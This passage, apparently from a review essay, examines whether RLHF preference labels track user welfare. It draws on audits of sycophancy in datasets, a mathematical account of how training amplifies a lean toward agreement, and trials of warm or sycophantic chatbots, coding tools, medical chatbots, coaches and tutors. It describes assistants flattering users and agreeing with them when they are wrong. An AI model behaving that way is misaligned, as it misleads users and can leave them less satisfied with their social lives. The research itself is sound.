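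The published figures also allow a rough estimate of $q$ on this one issue. In some pairs, the grader found that only one response wrongly agreed with the user. A label that served the user would usually favour the other response. The same applies to pairs in which only one response wrongly pushed back.

| Dataset | Pairs where only one response wrongly agrees | Label favours the other response | Pairs where only one response wrongly pushes back | Label favours the other response |
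|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 19.7% | 45% | 8.5% | 74% |
| HH-RLHF | 15.2% | 42% | 14.4% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 13.1% | 50% | 2.8% | 61% |

When the fault is unwarranted agreement, labels in two of the datasets favour the faulty response slightly more often than not. A reward model that predicted those labels more accurately would be slightly worse at picking the better response in such pairs. When the fault is unwarranted criticism, labels in all three datasets favour the better response more often than not. A liking for agreement would explain the direction of both results, but the labels disfavour unwarranted criticism by a wider margin than they favour unwarranted agreement, so raters also respond to something else. In at least 80% of pairs, the two responses don't differ in unwarranted agreement, so the label must depend on other qualities.

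These estimates compare labels with a grader's judgments of what was appropriate, which isn't the same as welfare. The grader matched the majority of human judges on about 92% of 299 test items, but was less consistent on the preference data. Two other language models matched its judgments of whether a response showed unwarranted agreement only 71% and 78% of the time. Random grading errors pull the estimates towards 50%, so the true figures may be further from 50%, whether above or below it.

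The preference for agreeable responses also appeared where agreement was inappropriate. In Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of the more agreeable response was 23.4 points on invalid claims about morals or relationships, larger than on valid factual claims. These are much the same situations as in Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes, where a person has behaved badly and wants to be told they haven't. The audit and the experiments are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Agreement has a weak effect on preferences across the data as a whole, but a strong one on at least one public site when people seek approval for something they did wrong.

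On the same kind of claim, the gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and 2.3 points in the other direction in Community Alignment. So a preference for unwarranted agreement isn't inevitable. The three datasets differ in their raters, instructions, prompts and responses, and the audit can't show which of these matters most. One plausible factor, as with ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, is the rater's personal stake in the answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that prolonged strain at work could also change what raters reward, whatever the response says about the user's beliefs.

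### How a small lean can grow in training

Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the labels they audited, and a small lean in labels can have a larger effect on the assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this step mathematically. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of training is a policy that multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Here $r$ is the response's score and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty. Let $s$ be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that agree with the user. As the penalty weakens, this share changes at the rate

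$$\frac{ds}{d(1/\lambda)} = s(1-s)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}})$$

where the two averages are the mean scores of responses that agree and of those that don't. Agreement becomes more common whenever agreeing responses score higher on average, even if many individual ones score badly.

For example, suppose raters choose a response that agrees with the user over one that doesn't 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.1 under the Bradley–Terry model. If 40% of the starting model's responses agree with the user, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the responses differ in no other way that affects the score, training raises the share to 64%. This example is only illustrative, because real responses differ in many ways and real training stops short of the ideal policy.

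The growth was much smaller in the one training experiment that Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran. They replaced human labels with an AI judge, whose written criteria emphasised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They trained other copies of the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that favoured the opposite of each value. Averaged over 20 values, the difference in unwarranted agreement between the two groups grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000. By the end, the difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

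Sycophancy also has sources other than preference labels. Across 14 finished models, placing a short description of the user directly before the question raised unwarranted agreement by about 7 percentage points, without any further training. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend toward more agreement and flattery in newer models. Newer models should show such a trend if training on approval steadily made assistants more sycophantic. But developers have also been training against sycophancy, as OpenAI did after it withdrew the GPT-4o update, so the pressure from approval training may be weak, or developers may have been offsetting it.

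## What trials and longitudinal studies find about users' wellbeing

People gave most of the ratings discussed so far within minutes of reading a reply. A few studies followed users for weeks or months and measured loneliness, mood or satisfaction with their social lives. Two randomised trials are the most relevant to preference labels, because the researchers varied the assistant's behaviour and measured both how much people liked it and their wellbeing. Other trials varied the topic of conversation or whether people used an assistant.

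### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the urge to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler can want to bet more and more while enjoying it less. A heart or a high rating mostly records liking, and a return visit mostly records wanting. Neither liking nor wanting is the same as benefit, since people can enjoy a habit and seek it out without being better off.

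Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether liking and wanting diverge when a chatbot behaves like someone seeking friendship.

### A friendlier assistant over four weeks

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race. They talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmest versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had their own experiences and revealed more about "themselves" as conversations went on. Half the participants discussed their emotional and personal lives, and the other half debated UK policy. Half of all participants had a chatbot with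 a memory of earlier conversations.

To make the five versions, the team used a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers. At one layer, the team added a fixed list $v$, multiplied by a chosen strength $\lambda$:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the layer's normal output and $h'$ is the output that replaces it. To find $v$, the researchers used about 16,000 synthetic examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted $v$ so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The five versions had strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Written instructions could have produced similar styles, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style midway through a conversation,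 models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. Once a week they rated their attachment to it. Before and after the month, they completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the results into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

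| Measure | Scale | Warm minus cold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 0–100 | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| Likeable | 0–100 | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| Helpful | 0–100 | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 0–100 | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Emotional health | standard deviations | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health | standard deviations | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

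The warm versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. People became bored with the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, and grew fonder of the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically use for training, overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking in the long run. But the warm versions were still ahead at the end, so short-term preferences correctly predicted which versions people would prefer. Because a preference label records only which response won, labels from the twentieth session would probably have favoured the warm versions too, though less often.

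Ratings peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1, where the chatbot's emotional displays may have struck people as excessive. Training on such ratings would therefore not push a model to extreme warmth, at least if the labelled data included examples of it.

Unlike engagement ratings, helpfulness ratings did not favor the warm versions over the cold ones on average, and this did not change over the month. The same users, judging the same conversations, would therefore have produced labels that favored warmth if asked about engagement, but not if asked about helpfulness. Developers choose the question when they write instructions for raters, whereas live signals such as hearts and thumbs-up don't specify what users are rating.

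Wanting changed differently from liking. The researchers measured wanting mainly as separation distress, or how strongly participants agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week. Separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week on average over the month, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. Meanwhile, participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

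The researchers fitted separate trend lines to each participant's liking and wanting. For 23% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. This pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with the warm versions. The difference was about 9 percentage points when they compared warm versions discussing personal matters with cold versions discussing policy.

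These figures probably overstate the danger. The classification depends only on the direction of each trend, however slight, so it isn't a diagnosis. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, and people can be sad to lose something pleasant without being dependent on it. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The warm versions as a group didn't receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

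The trial gives a fairly precise null result for emotional health. The interval excludes an average difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. A difference of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Participants felt better immediately after talking to a warm version, by 2.5 points, but this benefit also shrank over the month. The trial therefore shows that people can prefer one assistant to another for weeks when the two leave their emotional health the same, not that people prefer assistants that harm them.

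The topic of conversation made a small difference. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy, although they had liked the chatbot more at first. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had just one conversation, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. This suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than did harm, but the comparison is rough because the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies.

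The trial's main weakness is that it has no randomised group without a chatbot, so we can't tell from it whether either kind of assistant was good for people. Participants were also paid to hold short, scheduled conversations, so anyone inclined to talk to a chatbot for hours each night had little chance to do so with this one. The steering vector also doesn't isolate warmth. On a sycophancy benchmark, the steered model's score rose from 37% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used, so participants with the warm versions probably received more flattery as well.

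### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues varied sycophancy alone in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a set of five studies with 3,075 people in total. The longest lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, chosen to match the US census. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a control group with no study chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters.

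The three versions had the same instructions about tone and format. The sycophantic version also had instructions to affirm the user's views. Since ordinary models already tend to agree with users, the team used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies. The challenging version pointed out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning.

Participants liked the sycophantic chatbot best. After talking to it, people felt more understood, were in a better mood and had a stronger intention to follow its advice than people who used either of the other versions. Their feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, this gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral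 group.

Most measured outcomes outside the chat did not change. The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

| Outcome | Sycophantic minus neutral | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | no |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | no |
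| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | no |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | no |

On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with real-world social interactions was 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling easily understood by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. A statistical analysis linked this smaller gap to lower satisfaction, but the researchers did not manipulate the two separately, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain.

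Of the trials here, this one comes closest to showing that the assistant people prefer can leave them worse off. Most people chose the sycophantic version when offered all three. But the evidence of harm rests on a single measure, which the researchers had preregistered as exploratory. They found no effect on their main measures of lasting change or on mood over the three weeks. They also designed the conversation topics to make validation risky, having users discuss questionable actions such as cutting off a friend or neglecting sleep. Sycophancy may do less harm when a user's plan is sound.

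The result is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' null result for social health, since people can enjoy their friends slightly less without having fewer of them. Kirk and colleagues' questionnaires covered loneliness and the number of people someone can turn to, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked how satisfying people found their interactions.

Participants rated conversations with the sycophantic assistant as more helpful than those with the neutral one, whereas warmth made no difference to helpfulness ratings in the UK trial. A developer therefore can't assume that asking raters about helpfulness will remove the reward for validation, even if it removes the reward for friendliness. Asking about specific kinds of support may work better. In another of the five studies, 391 people discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral version and rated the kinds of support they had received.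 The sycophantic version scored much higher for making them feel validated (by 0.73 standard deviations), but almost the same for practical advice and new perspectives (a difference of 0.07, not significant).

### Advice, daily conversations and a break from AI

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,302 UK adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood and mental health into one well-being score. The advice group scored 0.09 lower than the control group right after the conversation, but only 0.02 lower at follow-up, with an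 interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Giving the model personal details about the user raised later well-being by 0.05, which brought the advice group level with the control group.

At follow-up, participants also rated whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who hadn't, and the difference was just as large for advice about hobbies as for personal advice. Like the well-being scores, the delayed ratings therefore showed no special benefit from personal advice. This agreement is mildly encouraging for developers who want to collect feedback later, though agreement about the absence of an effect is a weak test. The main limitation is that each person had a single conversation. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and the control group talked to an AI too, so the trial can't compare AI advice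 with a friend's advice or with none.

The best-known trial of longer use is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and analysed data from 981 of them. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, time with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it, both from 1 to 5.

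The assigned conditions made little difference. The regression coefficients for loneliness were −0.04 and −0.03 for the two voices compared with text, and +0.03 for personal conversations compared with open-ended ones. These estimates are hard to interpret because the analysis holds daily use constant. People with a voice chatbot used it for longer, so adjusting for use partly undoes the randomisation. Heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, after adjusting for their starting scores. This finding attracted attention, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so it may not have been the cause. The study also had no group without a chatbot. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds that 2,539 people had enrolled, so the analysis covers fewer than four in ten of them, mostly those who kept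 to the daily routine.

Shi and colleagues used the same trial to ask whether daily conversations change what people prefer. Over the four weeks, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (Participants could choose both.) Conversation topics were randomly assigned, and willingness to choose an AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal conversations but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal ones. A preference for AI support therefore comes partly from using it. This makes approval from established users harder to interpret as evidence of what suits people, because the assistant has already helped shape the preferences used to judge it.

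Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the effect of using AI at all by cutting off access to it. They recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, 84% of whom used it mainly for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites for two weeks in one group and for one day in the control group. The two-week group's scores on a standard loneliness scale fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the control group's. People in the two-week group also saw more people in person and reported more social support, but the study detected no effect on their emotional state or broader well-being. Some described asking family members for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked a chatbot.

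Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The increase is puzzling if AI use had been crowding out human contact, because by then people were free to use AI again. Their own reports suggested they were using it less than the control group, but the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference. They may have kept up new social habits, or the estimate may be off. In the two-week group, 86% of participants completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74% of the control group, and fewer answered the later one. Adjusting for this dropout gave similar results for the break itself. The researchers also chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, and in a study of that size, significant estimates of smaller effects tend to be too large. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could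 earn $80 for staying off AI, compared with less than $6 for the control group.

Another trial compared a chatbot with human contact. According to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues assigned nearly 300 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, talk daily to a chatbot built to be highly supportive, or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who texted another person were measurably less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. New students are especially likely to benefit from meeting a peer, so the advantage of human contact may be smaller for people who are settled or housebound.

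### An app built to improve well-being

Some assistants may improve wellbeing. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app in which a chatbot asks about the user's mood, talks it over and suggests an activity such as journaling, complimenting someone or going for a walk. They randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to the app or a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported 0.33 standard deviations more positive emotion than those on the waiting list. They also fared slightly better on loneliness, belonging and resilience. The groups did not differ detectably in depression, anxiety, stress or negative emotion.

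The benefit is larger than any effect on well-being in the trials of general assistants, but the waiting-list comparison is also more favourable to the app. Students on a waiting list know that they are getting nothing, and those with an app may report improvement because they expect it. Giving the control group a different app would have addressed this problem. The trial also can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the activities it recommended. Most of the other results only just reached statistical significance and would not remain significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares.

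Still, unlike the assistants in the other trials, Flourish had designers who wanted it to send users towards other people and activities, which could lower its scores on measures of engagement.

### Companion users over a year

Evidence on periods longer than a few weeks comes from panel studies, which survey the same people more than once but don't assign them to different conditions. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who were still using chatbots intensively, for company or to share personal matters, spent less time with other people and scored lower on a broad questionnaire about thriving. However, intensity of use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later once the analysis controlled for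 earlier well-being and current use.

The associations are small, and their direction is uncertain because the same follow-up survey measured current chatbot use, time with other people and current well-being. The researchers think chatbots displace human contact, which lowers well-being. It is equally possible that unhappy people withdraw from others and turn to a chatbot. The loss of 63% of the sample makes the findings less certain still, since people who quit the service or felt much worse may have been less likely to reply.

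*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, which tested whether chatbot use predicts loneliness or the reverse. Increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict later connection. The effect may run in both directions.

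Averages may also hide differences between users. ICT Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) describes an earlier Stanford study of Character.AI, which suggested that companions may reinforce loneliness in people with few social ties. But Ibrahim and colleagues checked in their three-week trial whether sycophancy affected people with weaker social networks more, and found no sign that it did.

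### From assistants to reward models

None of these researchers trained or compared reward models, so any conclusion about reward models is an inference. Kirk and colleagues made their versions with a steering vector, and Ibrahim and colleagues with written instructions. In both trials, people rated whole conversations instead of choosing between two replies to the same message.

A reward model fitted to ratings of how engaging a conversation was would tend to score moderately warm replies above cold ones. One fitted to choices between assistants like those in Ibrahim and colleagues' study would tend to score sycophantic replies higher. In both cases, a model with higher held-out accuracy would show the tendency more reliably. A policy trained on its scores would then move towards behaviour that, in the trials, left emotional health unchanged or made social life slightly less satisfying.

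The step from the labels to the trained policy is the least secure. The researchers designed the replies in the trials to differ mainly in warmth or agreement. In ordinary preference data, agreeableness has only a small effect on average, so a reward model might learn mostly about other qualities. However, Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking scores rose by almost one point a year on a 10-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their steered model at a strength of 0.28, a little over halfway from the unsteered version to the one people liked best. They suggest that training on short-term preferences may be responsible, but developers also give their assistants friendly personalities on purpose, and the trend alone isn't enough to separate the two causes.

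Any reward model trained on preference pairs would miss some effects on welfare. If Zhao and colleagues are right that people become lonelier because they ask an assistant instead of a coworker, both replies in a pair may contribute equally to that loneliness, and the preference label would not reflect it. Choosing the better reply would help only if one of them encouraged the user to involve other people, and a rater looking for a complete answer might well prefer the other.

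The trials could also miss benefits. Their questionnaires cover mood, loneliness and relationships, and most would show no change if an assistant helped someone fix a program or understand a contract. A more accurate reward model might produce an assistant that is better at such tasks, and users could benefit a good deal without any change in their scores.

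## Comparing preference with measured results in health, coding and learning

When an assistant helps someone finish a program, decide whether to go to hospital or pass an exam, researchers can check the result within minutes or weeks and compare it with what users liked. Few studies make exactly that comparison. More often, they compare the result with something close to preference, such as users' estimates of the time they saved, the hours they spent in an app or experts' judgments. The largest medical trial compares users' results with the chatbots' own test scores.

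### Programmers' preferences and speed

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) timed 243 programmers, mostly students, as they solved short coding tasks. Participants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with a model that suggested code as the participant typed, or with one that answered questions in a chat window. The researchers also recorded how often participants accepted a suggestion or copied code from a chat reply, and asked them afterwards to rate the model's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

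| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average, and only GPT-3.5 saved a statistically significant amount of time. Mozannar and colleagues' conclusion that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance is too strong for the table. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, so the model people preferred was also the best of the three. Preference and performance disagreed only for the two CodeLlama models, where people liked the larger one less but worked faster with it (23% faster in the chat version, with an interval from 3% to 39%). Even there, the differences in acceptance and copying could be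 due to chance. The researchers later added GPT-4o, without randomising people between it and the other models. It received the highest rating, but people using it were not significantly faster than those using GPT-3.5's chat version.

Participants' comments suggest why CodeLlama-34b was unpopular. Its chat replies took about 10 seconds, twice as long as the other models', and its suggestions often ignored the surrounding code or came in the wrong programming language. Programmers notice these problems immediately, but they can't easily tell when a task took a minute less than it would have with another model.

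The researchers also checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the program after 15, 30 and 60 seconds, when people had had time to read or run the code. This slightly later signal matched the order by speed better, with suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b surviving more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. However, people accepted so few of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions that they may have chosen only the obviously good ones.

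### What developers believed about their speed

A widely cited trial of professional programmers measured belief instead of preference. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, written for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude models from that period.

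Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Although they misjudged the tool's effect, they were fairly good at judging how long individual tasks would take, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Each developer did each task only once, with AI or without it, so nobody could compare the two times for the same task.

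After the trial ended, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which is a little evidence that they preferred having it. Some had said that working with AI took less effort, and a person may reasonably accept slower work that is less tiring. Becker and colleagues think that so many would not have kept using it unless they were getting something of value. But the developers also mistakenly thought the tool saved them time, which may have been part of its appeal.

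The slowdown applies to tools from early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August of that year, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and they now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

Developers' reluctance to work without AI probably made these estimates of the speed-up too low. Some declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. However, it had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the reluctance.

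By late 2025, developers' preference for AI tools probably agreed with the measured results. But most developers had also wanted to keep the tools a few months earlier, when the tools were slowing them down. Their preference may have grown stronger as the tools improved, but no one could have used it to tell when the tools began to save time.

Self-reported gains have the same weakness. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, and they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. Their answers may be right, but the survey had no measured results to check them against.

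### Medical decisions

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) summarises a trial with 1,298 participants chosen to resemble the UK's adult population. Each read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use a chatbot and others to rely on their usual sources, such as an online search or their own judgement.

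The chatbot users did not make better decisions than the control group. The press release's subheading describes chatbots as "less helpful than search engines", which overstates the finding.

This trial tests whether a model's performance carries over to the people who use it, but not whether they preferred the chatbots that helped them most. The models had done well on standard tests of medical knowledge, where each question contains all the information needed to answer it. In the trial, participants often didn't know which symptoms to mention, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and replies mixed good advice with bad. A developer who judges a reward model by the trained policy's scores on public tests, as Malik and colleagues did, would not detect these problems.

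In the coding study, test scores were a somewhat better guide to how much a model helped people. CodeLlama-34b's chat version scored 19% higher than the 7b version on HumanEval, a standard coding test, and people worked faster with it. GPT-3.5's score was another 85% higher, but people using it were only 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

There is little evidence on whether patients would prefer the more accurate medical reply. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, a 2026 study of medical reasoning, five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians clearly distinguished between the chatbots on accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated them all favourably, with little difference. The ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand,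 but laypeople placed more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians considered accurate. With fifteen raters, the study is too small to be conclusive, and nobody in it acted on the advice.

### Coaching people to exercise

Liking the coach might matter more here, because a coach's advice only helps if the person follows it. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, compared three chatbots that coached people over WhatsApp. One had instructions not to show empathy, one kept GPT-4o's ordinary manner, and one had a module that imitated how health professionals respond to discouraged patients. Thirteen people used all three in rotation over six weeks.

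| Average | No empathy | Ordinary | Clinical empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the advice (1–5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| Intention to follow it (1–5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Step count, self-reported | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |

People walked least with the version they rated most useful, and Li, Liang and colleagues suggest that empathy can influence people who don't consciously notice it. On this evidence, though, the ratings and the step counts could equally well agree. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, and the step counts have margins of about 700 either way. The study lost or excluded 20 of its original 33 participants. Steps also rose over the six weeks whichever chatbot people used.

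*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) had better measurements because its 54 participants wore activity trackers. The researchers randomly assigned them to use an exercise app for four weeks, either with an AI coach or without the coach and its generated messages. Those with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app, enjoyed exercise more and believed more strongly that it was doing them good. Both groups became more active, and the number of people meeting the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled, but the trackers showed no clear advantage for the group with the coach. The researchers did not design the trial to detect one, and they suggest enjoyment may matter more later, when people have to keep the habit up.

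A larger trial shows a similar gap between engagement and results. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, describes how Mathioudakis and colleagues assigned 368 people to a diabetes prevention programme led by either an AI or a human coach. More people completed the AI version (117, against 93), but 23 people in each group met the combined target for weight loss and exercise. A person may complete a programme without preferring it, for example because its hours are more convenient. Still, a company that chose the AI programme for its higher completion rate would have expected it to improve health more than the human-led one, when the two did about equally well.

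### Students' satisfaction and exam scores

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, in which unrestricted AI help improved students' practice results but lowered their scores when they later worked alone. It also cites a 2026 experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which knowledge-test scores rose after students had used AI to study and write. Neither result is about preference, but the first shows how a student could have good reason to like a tool while using it and still do worse later without it.

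The largest recent trial measured both students' satisfaction and their unaided results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors designed AI aids for their own courses, such as simulated clients for students to interview or tutors that set practice questions. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce the aids immediately or a term later.

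Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. That gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Scores on the universities' usual course evaluations did not rise; the estimated change was −0.11, and the interval excludes increases above 0.10. An A/B test that measured only satisfaction would therefore have missed a substantial benefit.

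Unlike the course evaluations, students' opinions of the aids themselves agreed with the exam results, at least in direction. Among the 2,019 students who completed a survey about the aids, 16 times as many thought the aids had improved their experience as thought they had made it worse. The survey is weaker evidence than the course evaluations, because only 41% of the students with the aids responded and there was no control group. But course evaluations also reflect the lecturer, the workload and the grading, which may have obscured students' opinions of one new tool.

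Northcutt and colleagues compared results with the preferences of experts. Students spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos. The tutoring was for the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate courses. The 2,383 students in the analysis answered one set of questions before the hour and a different set after it, both without help. Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and by about as much as those with a human tutor.

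Separately, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons of model-written lesson plans and practice problems. A Bradley–Terry analysis of their choices showed that they clearly preferred some models to others, but low-ranked models still taught students about as well as human tutors did.

The experts' preferences could still predict differences in learning too small for this study to detect. Each AI tutor taught only about 170 sessions, and students' gains varied widely, so each tutor's average is uncertain by roughly 2.5 percentage points either way. Expert and student reactions did agree on practice problems. In the mathematical section, students disputed fewer of the practice answers from models whose problems the experts had liked.

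Expert approval and results also agreed in a trial by the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. Human tutors supervised an AI model as it taught mathematics to pupils in five UK secondary schools, and could rewrite any message before sending it. They approved 76.4% of its drafts, changing at most a character or two. Among the 165 pupils in the trial, those taught by the supervised model did at least as well on every measure as those who chatted with a human tutor. The trial shows that a model whose drafts experts approve can teach well, but not that pupils learn more from the drafts experts like best, because the tutors corrected the ones they disliked.

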